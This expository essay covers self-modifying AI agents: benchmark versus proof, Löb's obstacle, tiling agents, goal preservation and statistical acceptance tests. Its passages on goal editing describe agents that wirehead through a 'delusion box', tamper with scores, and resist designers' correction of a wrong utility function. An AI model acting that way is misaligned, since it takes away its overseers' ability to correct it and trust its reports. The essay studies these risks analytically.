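Proof is harder still for an agent built on a language model. The model is easy to describe formally, since it is a fixed calculation on a large set of numbers, but nobody knows how to get from that description to a useful general statement about what the model will do with a new tool. People find out by running it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace proofs with benchmark tests because, they argue, it is impossible in practice to prove whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial without restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, a coding agent would seem to benefit from a tool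 for running tests, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent when it works with others.

A proof would be easy under some restrictive assumptions. Suppose the agent's future work will consist of exactly the 100 tasks in its benchmark, and the model will always use the same random numbers to choose its words. Then running both versions on all 100 tasks would prove which one solves more. In practice, a proof is hard partly because the model is complex and partly because the agent lacks a premise that connects those 100 tasks to its real future work and is both true and precise enough to use in a proof.

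The argument also has exceptions, and Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract only that "most changes" are beyond proof. If a new search tool always returns exactly the same text as the old one, but faster, the model reads the same words and chooses its replies with the same probabilities. Unless something else depends on timing, the agent will do the same things sooner. A proof of this doesn't need to describe the model's behaviour. But it wouldn't cover the changes that the Darwin Gödel Machine made to itself, such as better editing tools and new ways of handling long inputs, because these change what the model reads or does, so the argument still holds for them.

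### What AI-written proofs can cover

Language models have made proving things about code much less work. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's mistakes do little harm, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker can be a small program even when the proof is very long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. Lean's checker has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

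Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification firm, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs. According to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to find crashes. It turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote about 180 million lines of proof that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. It also repaired bugs it found, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes.

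The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is impressive, but the tasks were not equivalent. The seL4 proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than proving that it doesn't crash. The new proofs cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved stronger properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker accepts without proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification,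 the model and the assumptions.

Errors can also lie outside the specification. Ten AI agents built a data-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct, according to kirancodes.me. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that a tester ran it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

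A self-modifying agent could use such proofs for some claims about its new search tool but not for others.

| Claim about the new tool | What a proof has to describe |
|---|---|
| It returns the same results as the old tool | Both tools, and how files can change |
| It never reads or writes outside its own memory | The new tool and the processor |
| It stays within a time limit on projects up to a given size | The new tool and the cost of each instruction |
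| It helps the agent repair more bugs | The language model's behaviour and the agent's future work |

The claim that results are equal is especially convenient because the old tool serves as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* project used a single definition of a correct translation for all 1,276 statements of a textbook, which AI translated from one proof language to another. The project took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. An agent's designers could likewise define "same results" once and apply that definition to every change meant only to save time.

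Memory safety and time limits are useful requirements, but a tool that returns nothing can meet both, so meeting them doesn't make a change an improvement. For most self-modifications, the last claim in the table is what matters, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply the axioms that claim needs. Where proof is too difficult, Hibbard proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

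### Limits that self-improvement can't remove

Lu shows that Rice's theorem still applies to an agent however much it improves itself. Let A stand for the outside resources that the agent can consult, such as a database, and let C(A) be the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program can decide using A. The program may use any amount of time and memory, but it must always finish. If the agent and all its revisions use only A, then every decision procedure it ever produces solves a problem in C(A), even if the agent rewrites the part that makes the revisions.

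Self-modification can't extend what a program can decide, because one fixed program can imitate the whole process. It runs version 1 until version 1 has written version 2, runs version 2 until it has written version 3, and continues to whichever version is wanted. The fixed program can therefore decide anything that version 1,000 can. Whether an arbitrary program using A will ever finish is a question outside C(A), so no series of self-modifications can produce a method for answering it.

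New outside resources can enlarge the class, but only to what a program could decide with the old and new resources together. A finite file, such as a set of trained weights, doesn't enlarge it, because a programmer could have included that file in the original program.

None of this limits how useful self-improvement can be in practice. C(A) ignores speed, so a program that needs a billion years to choose a chess move and one that needs a second can belong to the same class. A suitable program in the class is also of no use to an agent that has not found it. An agent could become much faster and more capable without ever deciding a problem outside C(A).

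## Can an agent prove that its rewritten self can be trusted?

A coding agent that replaces its file-search tool only has to check how well the new tool finds files. If it replaces the part of itself that looks for proofs, it has to trust decisions that haven't been made yet, because the new part will approve all later changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent acts only after proving that the action achieves its goal, and it tries to build a successor with the same goal and rule. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

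Suppose a coding agent may run a command only after proving that the command leaves the user's files intact. It has written a new version of itself that uses the same axioms but finds proofs ten times as fast. The agent can't predict which commands the new version will run, because it would have to do all of the new version's work first, at a tenth of the speed. So it has to reason about the rule the new version follows. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper in which Fallenstein and Soares call such reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who argued that people can't predict what minds smarter than their own will do.

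The agent's argument for the new version would go like this, with T standing for the axioms that both versions use:

1. The successor runs a command only if it has found a proof in T that the command is safe.
2. So if the successor runs a command, T proves that the command is safe.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So every command the successor runs is safe.

The agent can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading the successor's code. It must also prove line 3 in T, which is impossible if T is consistent, even though the agent already acts on whatever it proves in T.

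### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for "T proves X", where T is any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can establish that any proof it gives of a statement would be trustworthy only if it can already prove that statement.

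The proof uses three properties of provability:

- Checking: if T proves X, then T also proves □X, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
- Combining: T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- Introspection: T proves □X → □□X.

It also needs a sentence S that refers to itself, much like Sipser's self-reproducing instruction. S states "if T proves this sentence, then X", so T proves that S is equivalent to □S → X. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, writes the proof out in twelve lines. In outline:

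1. Assume that T proves □X → X.
2. Now reason inside T and suppose □S. Since S is equivalent to □S → X, combining gives □□S → □X. Introspection gives □□S, so □X follows. T therefore proves □S → □X.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together show that T proves □S → X.
4. But that is what S states, so T proves S.
5. By checking, T proves □S. By line 3, T proves X.

This argument holds whether or not X is true. If X is "0 = 1", then a system that proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1. The coding agent's line 3 covers every statement, including "deleting the user's files leaves them intact". If T could prove line 3, it would prove that statement too, and the agent would be free to delete the files. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

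The obstacle can stop an agent even when its successor would do no harm. In *A simple model of the loebstacle*, an agent quits in such a case because it can't prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic were inconsistent, the successor's first search for a proof would succeed, whatever statement the successor was trying to prove.

### The procrastination paradox

Adding line 3 to the axioms anyway would be dangerous even apart from formal logic, as Fallenstein and Soares show with a simple example. An agent wants a button to be pressed, but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it may as well wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

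This argument assumes only that the agent trusts its later self. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same failure in a 2013 system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities instead of proofs to get around the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids the failure because the obstacle keeps it from justifying a delay, so it presses the button at once. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the aim of work on the problem as letting an agent reason about its successors without inconsistency or conservatism.

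### Ways round the obstacle

One approach is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ is trustworthy. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite.

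In the discussion *Escaping the loebian obstacle*, a proponent suggests that the agent could believe, outside its logic L, that L is sound. A critic replies that L plus this belief is just a larger logic L′, and the agent still can't trust anyone who reasons in L′, including itself. The proponent answers that the successor's actions rest on proofs in L, so the agent needn't trust L′. This is enough for one rewrite, but a successor that is to build its own successor also needs the extra belief, and its actions then rest on L′.

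Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of true theories, each of which proves that the next can be trusted, so an agent can rewrite itself any number of times. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t", where a computer can check each case. One example is "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to t". Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total rewards can also take this form if later rewards count for less and less. "The button gets pressed eventually" does not have this form, so an agent can't use this kind of trust to justify waiting forever to press it.

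Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took the name **parametric polymorphism** from programming, where it means code written once that works for many types of data. In their version, the agent's axioms mention a number κ without giving its value. Like the 7 in T₇, κ counts the trust that remains. When the successor proves something about κ, the agent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. T₆ is weaker than T₇, but κ − 1 is just as unspecified as κ, so every generation can use the same axioms.

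In an endless line of successors, κ can't be an ordinary whole number, because no such number can go down by 1 forever without passing zero. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, finds the draft's constructions for endless lines clever but "nonstandard", and thinks nonstandard constructions are probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

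Weaver's proposal replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The axioms let a system infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. With this restriction, a system can prove without contradiction that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then adds the box rule, under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A would permit.

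Suppose the coding agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems, and the assistant reports that it has proved a command safe. In ordinary logic, the agent can't act on the report until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. The box rule lets it act immediately. The rule also helps if the agent has proved that, for each project size n, it could prove a tool correct on projects of that size, but can't prove the general statement that the tool is correct for all sizes.

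The drawback is that the agent acts on assertibility, which is weaker than truth. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, no false statement of arithmetic becomes provably assertible. But consistency alone isn't enough. One consistent but false set of axioms proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and since everything follows from 0 = 1, the box rule would then permit every action.

The box rule is also not enough for a successor that acts on its own, because the agent must approve all of the successor's future judgements in advance. Weaver therefore returns to unspecified numbers and gives each agent in the line its own number κ, one lower than its predecessor's. The alternative is to let the new version think but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite.

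**Löb-safe logics.** Ahrenbach shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two logics without introspection, one of the properties that Löb's proof needs. Without it, an agent can believe X without believing that it believes X. In both logics, an agent believes X only if it has some reason to think that it knows X. The drawback is that the agent doesn't always know what it knows.

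Giving up introspection doesn't remove every contradiction. In both of Ahrenbach's logics, whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. The sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" then leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, so the sentence is true. This argument makes the sentence a theorem, so the agent does know it. This is the knower paradox, and it doesn't use introspection. An agent that acts on proofs can't give up introspection anyway, because □X → □□X is a theorem of any standard system strong enough for Löb's argument.

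Earlier arguments that an idealised knowing machine can't know its own code all assumed that the machine knows that what it knows is true. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) drops this assumption and constructs a machine that does know its own code. A self-rewriting agent would ideally know both its own code and that what it knows is true.

Designers can also establish for themselves that a self-modifying system can be trusted. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every self-modification must come with a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though it changes while it runs. If the proof checker never changes, people who believe the axioms can conclude that every accepted change has the required property. The system doesn't have to prove that its own axioms are trustworthy, but it can't replace its checker.

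### Does the obstacle affect Gödel machines?

A Gödel machine's target theorem is about the utility of switching to new code, not about whether that code can be trusted. A contributor to the discussion *AI reflection problem* stresses that the machine compares whole programs and never has to approve a new proof checker separately. The machine doesn't seem to need line 3 of the coding agent's argument if the new code is a simple program whose behaviour it can work out.

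Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines. If the new version will keep searching for proofs in the same axioms, its utility depends on rewrites it has yet to choose. To show that those rewrites will be good, the old version needs line 3. It could still approve a new version with weaker axioms, but then each rewrite would leave the machine able to prove less.

The other difficulty concerns the value of keeping the current version. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they aren't, its current proof searcher could prove anything, and might by luck "prove" that the machine should switch to the best possible program. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching now is strictly better than keeping the current version. This applies even if the new version contains no proof searcher.

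These views conflict less than they seem to. Comparing utilities helps when the machine can calculate what the new code will do, but not when the new code will make decisions the machine can't foresee, which is the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind. As with the machine that was offered a reward for finding a contradiction in its own axioms, a known, finite lifetime turns the obstacle into a matter of computing resources, though the machine may need far more than it has.

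### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a different approach. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, let □X mean "the agent gives X a probability of at least 90%". An agent may give 90% to X and 90% to "if X, then Y" but only 80% to Y. The combining property then fails, and so does Löb's proof. Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

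In Demski and colleagues' definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

Many agents would want to rewrite the way they make decisions. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the agent gets $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. An agent that decides after seeing heads refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, selects the action that the agent would have wanted to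 commit to in advance, so an updateless agent pays without having to rewrite itself.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

A policy π is a table that gives an action for every observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite other entries in the table. Every self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged, such as a robot pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The effective policy, eff(π), is the result of replacing each self-modification with its counterpart, writing the self-modification's changes directly into the table, and repeating until no self-modifications are left.

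| Day | Policy π | Effective policy eff(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Edit own code so that Tuesday's action becomes "run the tests" | Pretend to make the edit |
| Tuesday | Skip the tests | Run the tests |

Demski and colleagues assume Policy Fairness, which means that only effective behaviour affects utility:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility.

An environment that rewarded agents for being written in one programming language rather than another would be unfair in this sense. Some assumption of fairness is necessary, because an environment could otherwise penalize agents for not rewriting themselves.

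An updateless agent compares whole policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a policy π contains a self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains none, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy there is an equally good one without self-modification, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

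Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation. No version of it ever has to trust another, and it does no real reasoning about its later selves. A powerful agent can't settle all its future actions in advance, so it has to do new thinking in new situations. Vingean reflection is about trusting that thinking.

The theorem also leaves out the usual reason for self-improvement, which is to compute faster. In this model a table of actions takes no time to compute, so a faster proof searcher that leads to the same actions has no value. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no incentive to change itself, but does not help it decide whether to accept an upgrade.

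### Choosing one action at a time

In an earlier version of updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its action for each observation separately, while uncertain about its other choices. The agent can therefore fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it picks red. It would gain by rewriting itself into an agent that chooses a whole policy at once.

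To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues first assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. The agent then doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. They dislike this version too, because the agent's trust in itself follows directly from the assumption that its decisions are good. In their main theorem, they prove the same conclusion from five more detailed assumptions.

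| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification changes exactly one other entry in the policy, and can't force a further self-modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying an entry is worth the same as pretending to modify it when the policy already contains the new entry |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects a later choice made by maximising to be worth at least as much as the best choice actually is |
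| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action it will judge best on its own is also best in combination with its present action |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, without knowing which action the rule will select |

The proof concerns a self-modification that would fix one later action. By Fine-Grained Fairness, making this modification is worth the same as pretending to make it while the later action is already in place. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect this best value if it leaves the later choice to maximisation. By the last two assumptions, its own decision rule will make that choice, so the agent gains nothing by fixing the action now.

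This result does involve Vingean reflection, because the agent doesn't know what it will do later, only how it will decide. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards, the average error goes to zero. The paper proves similar results for errors about coordination and about the agent's own decision procedure.

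Some of these results also require the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent. The paper replaces this requirement in two ways. The agent can settle for the best policy within a restricted class, where it can check the necessary conditions itself. Or it can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but for an ever smaller share of the time. It can explore irreversible self-modifications without making them, by acting as the edited agent would have to act. An agent that makes only one decision can't explore in this way.

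The follow-up still assumes Limited Self-Modification, so its theorem does not cover a rewrite of the whole decision procedure. A long-run average error of zero also allows occasional mistakes, and a single mistaken self-modification may be permanent.

### Is the obstacle an artefact of demanding proof?

Arguably, the Löbian obstacle is a problem only for agents that insist on logical proof. People don't need proof to trust a colleague or their own judgement next week. Demski has lost interest in the logical approach to tiling for related reasons. Demski thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough and need less suspicious-looking devices, and that maximising expected value describes an agent better than proving each action safe does. Demski would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and that those properties tile.

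*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of simulated steps. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but the simulation gives no direct evidence about what the successor does after the last step.

An agent that gives up proof still needs some reason to trust its later judgements. The agent with the button uses no formal logic, but it still goes wrong because it relies on a later self that relies on a still later one. In the main theorem of Demski and colleagues, the reason for trust is an assumption about how well the agent can value choices it hasn't made yet. The follow-up replaces that assumption with experience, which works for decisions that recur. Demski and colleagues point out that experience can't show whether a self-modification that permanently changes the agent is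 good, since at any finite time the agent has seen only some of the consequences.

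## Would an agent keep its goals if it could edit them?

If a new file-search tool works badly, an agent can go back to the old one. A change of goals is harder to reverse, because the agent will judge every later change by its new goals, including a change back. Whether an agent would edit its goals depends on how it calculates the edit's value.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system would protect its utility function, because it would judge a change by its current goals, and a successor with different goals would usually do less to achieve them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists an upgrade to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The page also describes exceptions. A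 system that has become very poor might accept a marketer's payment for adopting the goal of promoting the marketer's products. It would still be judging by its present goals, which it expects to serve better with the money.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that one kind of agent would keep its utility function. After each observation, the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will use next. It takes the pair with the highest expected utility, and changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Another policy could be strictly better only if it made a better choice in some later situation. But the present policy already makes the best choice in every situation, so the agent keeps it, and its utility function too. Hibbard notes that this result agrees with Schmidhuber's rule for when a Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function. The agent can still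 learn about the world, because learning is part of how it makes predictions.

### Actions that set the next goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped the condition about strict improvement and compared different ways of calculating value. In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, like a chess move. The other sets the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. At each step the utility function gives a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores like this:

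total = score₁ + γ × score₂ + γ² × score₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). The score depends only on what happens in the world, so the agent gets no penalty for modifying itself. A penalty would also discourage useful changes such as faster code, and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful ones.

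Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with "return 1", which gives every outcome the top score. Whether the agent uses the command depends on which of three kinds it is:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time.
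- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it changes.
- A **realistic** agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but takes into account that the changed version will choose the actions.

Suppose the agent will play two games, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with γ = 0.9. It wins 60% of its games when it tries to. It can use the bug only during the first game, and doing so doesn't affect that game. If it uses the bug, every move is then equally good by its new utility function, so it plays the second game at random and loses.

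| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching to "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to "return 1" is optimal because it yields the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have the same value, so the agent may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. A successor that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected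 value now, so the agent doesn't choose it. This guarantee is a form of tiling and covers only situations that the agent reaches.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent does well by its original goals almost by definition. Their results are more useful for showing that Omohundro's argument requires an agent that foresees the effects of its self-modifications and judges them by its present utility function. A designer could easily build an agent that doesn't do both.

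A realistic agent also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, it will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any random exploration they built in, since exploring usually lowers expected utility according to its current beliefs.

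### Agents that control their own inputs

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't stop the chess agent from reprogramming the chessboard to report wins. Its utility function would be the same as before, but the reward would no longer depend on playing well. (Researchers have since caught language-model agents tampering with their scores.)

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this problem with a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They compared four agents based on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward signal, so it sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will do this once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 71% when r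 is 0.6. An agent whose goal is to see a certain pattern has the box display that pattern, and an agent that wants to predict its observations has the box produce easy ones. The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has no lasting use for the box because it can't learn about the world from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine's design wouldn't prevent it from using the box either. If its utility function counts the reward it receives, a proof that the box will increase that reward is a good reason to use it.

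They then allowed the environment to edit the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that can give itself full reward forever can lose that reward only if its code is changed. In a simple case where any edit would turn it into a program that no longer produces reward, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

An agent may also give up its code willingly. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything except one default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility maximiser accepts because nothing else would bring as much reward. If the offer isn't real, the agent gets very little and can't do anything about it.

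Hibbard suggests calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, the agent guesses the next position of a switch that moves to a random position every fourth step. It is right 87.5% of the time if it watches the switch but only half the time if it replaces its observations with false ones, so it does not replace them. Hibbard shows this for two small examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also points out that in a fully predictable world, the agent would have no reason to keep watching once it had an accurate model.

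### Small errors that compound

The agents in these arguments choose perfectly, given what they believe and want. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took Everitt and colleagues' model and made the agent slightly imperfect in four ways. For each, they calculated how much of the value still available at step t the agent could lose in the worst case.

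| Imperfection | Limit on the loss at step t | Does it grow with t? |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices are worth up to ε less than the best ones | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
| It discounts the future too heavily | Depends on the right and wrong discount factors | No |

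To prove the first limit, suppose that the version running at step t will lose an amount δ of the value still available. Discounted to step 1, this loss is only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent was within ε of the best at step 1, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε. But δ itself can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t until it reaches all the value still available.

With γ = 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100. If its choices are within 0.1 of the best, the possible loss starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold about every 229 steps, so it can reach the full 100 after about 690 steps. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes very close to this limit. With these numbers, it scores 1 at each of the first 688 steps, then rewrites itself into a version that scores 0 forever. At the start, this plan is worth only 0.1 less than the best one, so the agent may choose it. Heavier discounting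 speeds up the decline. If γ is 0.9 and the error is the same fraction of the maximum, the agent can lose everything after about 66 steps.

Someone who really cares that much less about the future has lost only 0.1. But designers may discount later rewards merely because planning far ahead takes too much computation, even though they still want the agent to work well years from now.

Errors in the agent's beliefs or goals don't compound in this way, because the agent still chooses perfectly by those beliefs and goals and won't adopt a successor it considers worse. These errors can still cause large losses. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, one action is completely safe, while another has a 2% chance of breaking a machine for good each time. An agent that believes both are 99% safe may always choose the second. With γ = 0.99, it loses about two-thirds of the available value,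 but it would lose just as much if it couldn't modify itself.

The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves depends on when the error limit applies. If a fixed agent's choices are within ε of the best in every situation, it never loses more than ε. For the self-modifying agent, the theorem limits the error only at the start. If every successor also stayed within ε of the best from its own starting point, the errors wouldn't compound.

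The exponential decline is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decline this way. Their model also assumes that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct the agent. They see their result as another reason to work on systems that people can correct, although a realistic agent would resist correction.

### Does a trained network have a utility function?

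The theorems assume that the agent has an explicit utility function and uses it to compare its options. A trained neural network may not have one. The formula that scores its outputs during training is part of the training program. The finished network may not contain that formula, and may not use any formula to judge changes to itself.

Everitt and colleagues show that, without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives the maximum score whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose. This is true of careful and reckless policies alike, so knowing that a network behaves as if it were maximising some utility function doesn't help predict whether it would protect its goals.

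Omohundro expects self-improving systems to work out explicit utility functions for themselves. *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) gives the example of a chess player that is also supposed to play checkers and has to decide how much each game matters. Many weightings could be consistent with how the system played before. The theorems could protect the utility function it settles on, but they don't determine which one it chooses.

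Limited computing power is another gap. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that can be part of the world it reasons about. It is unclear how this agent would treat recursive self-improvement, because it has unlimited computing power.

It can also be hard to tell which changes affect an agent's goals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a real agent as a physical system whose parts can change and work at cross purposes. A coding agent built on a language model is directed partly by its weights and partly by its prompt, which may contain a rule such as "never edit the tests". If the agent drops that rule while shortening its prompt to save space, it may have changed its goals without comparing the old ones with the new, much as an ignorant agent might. To avoid this, it would have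 to predict how the model will behave without the rule. Everitt and colleagues simply assume that an agent knows the consequences of its self-modifications.

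## What can statistical tests guarantee in place of proof?

An agent that can't work out what a change will do can still try it on a sample of tasks. The sample may mislead the agent, but a statistical test can limit how often this happens. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with such a test. Its system keeps a change only if the change earns an improvement certificate by passing a test that a useless change would pass with at most a small probability, chosen beforehand.

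The certificate establishes less than Schmidhuber's target theorem. It compares the average scores of the new and old versions on one kind of task. It doesn't account for the value of searching longer or the effect on later self-modifications, such as the repair that the logging edit made possible.

### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

Suppose an agent writes 20 new versions of itself, all as good as the current one, and each has a 60% chance of solving any given task. On 100 tasks, the average version scores 60, but the best of the 20 will score about 69. If the agent picks the top scorer, it will appear to have gained 9 points without having improved. Choosing by a noisy score selects for luck as well as quality, and the winner's luck tends to increase with the number of candidates.

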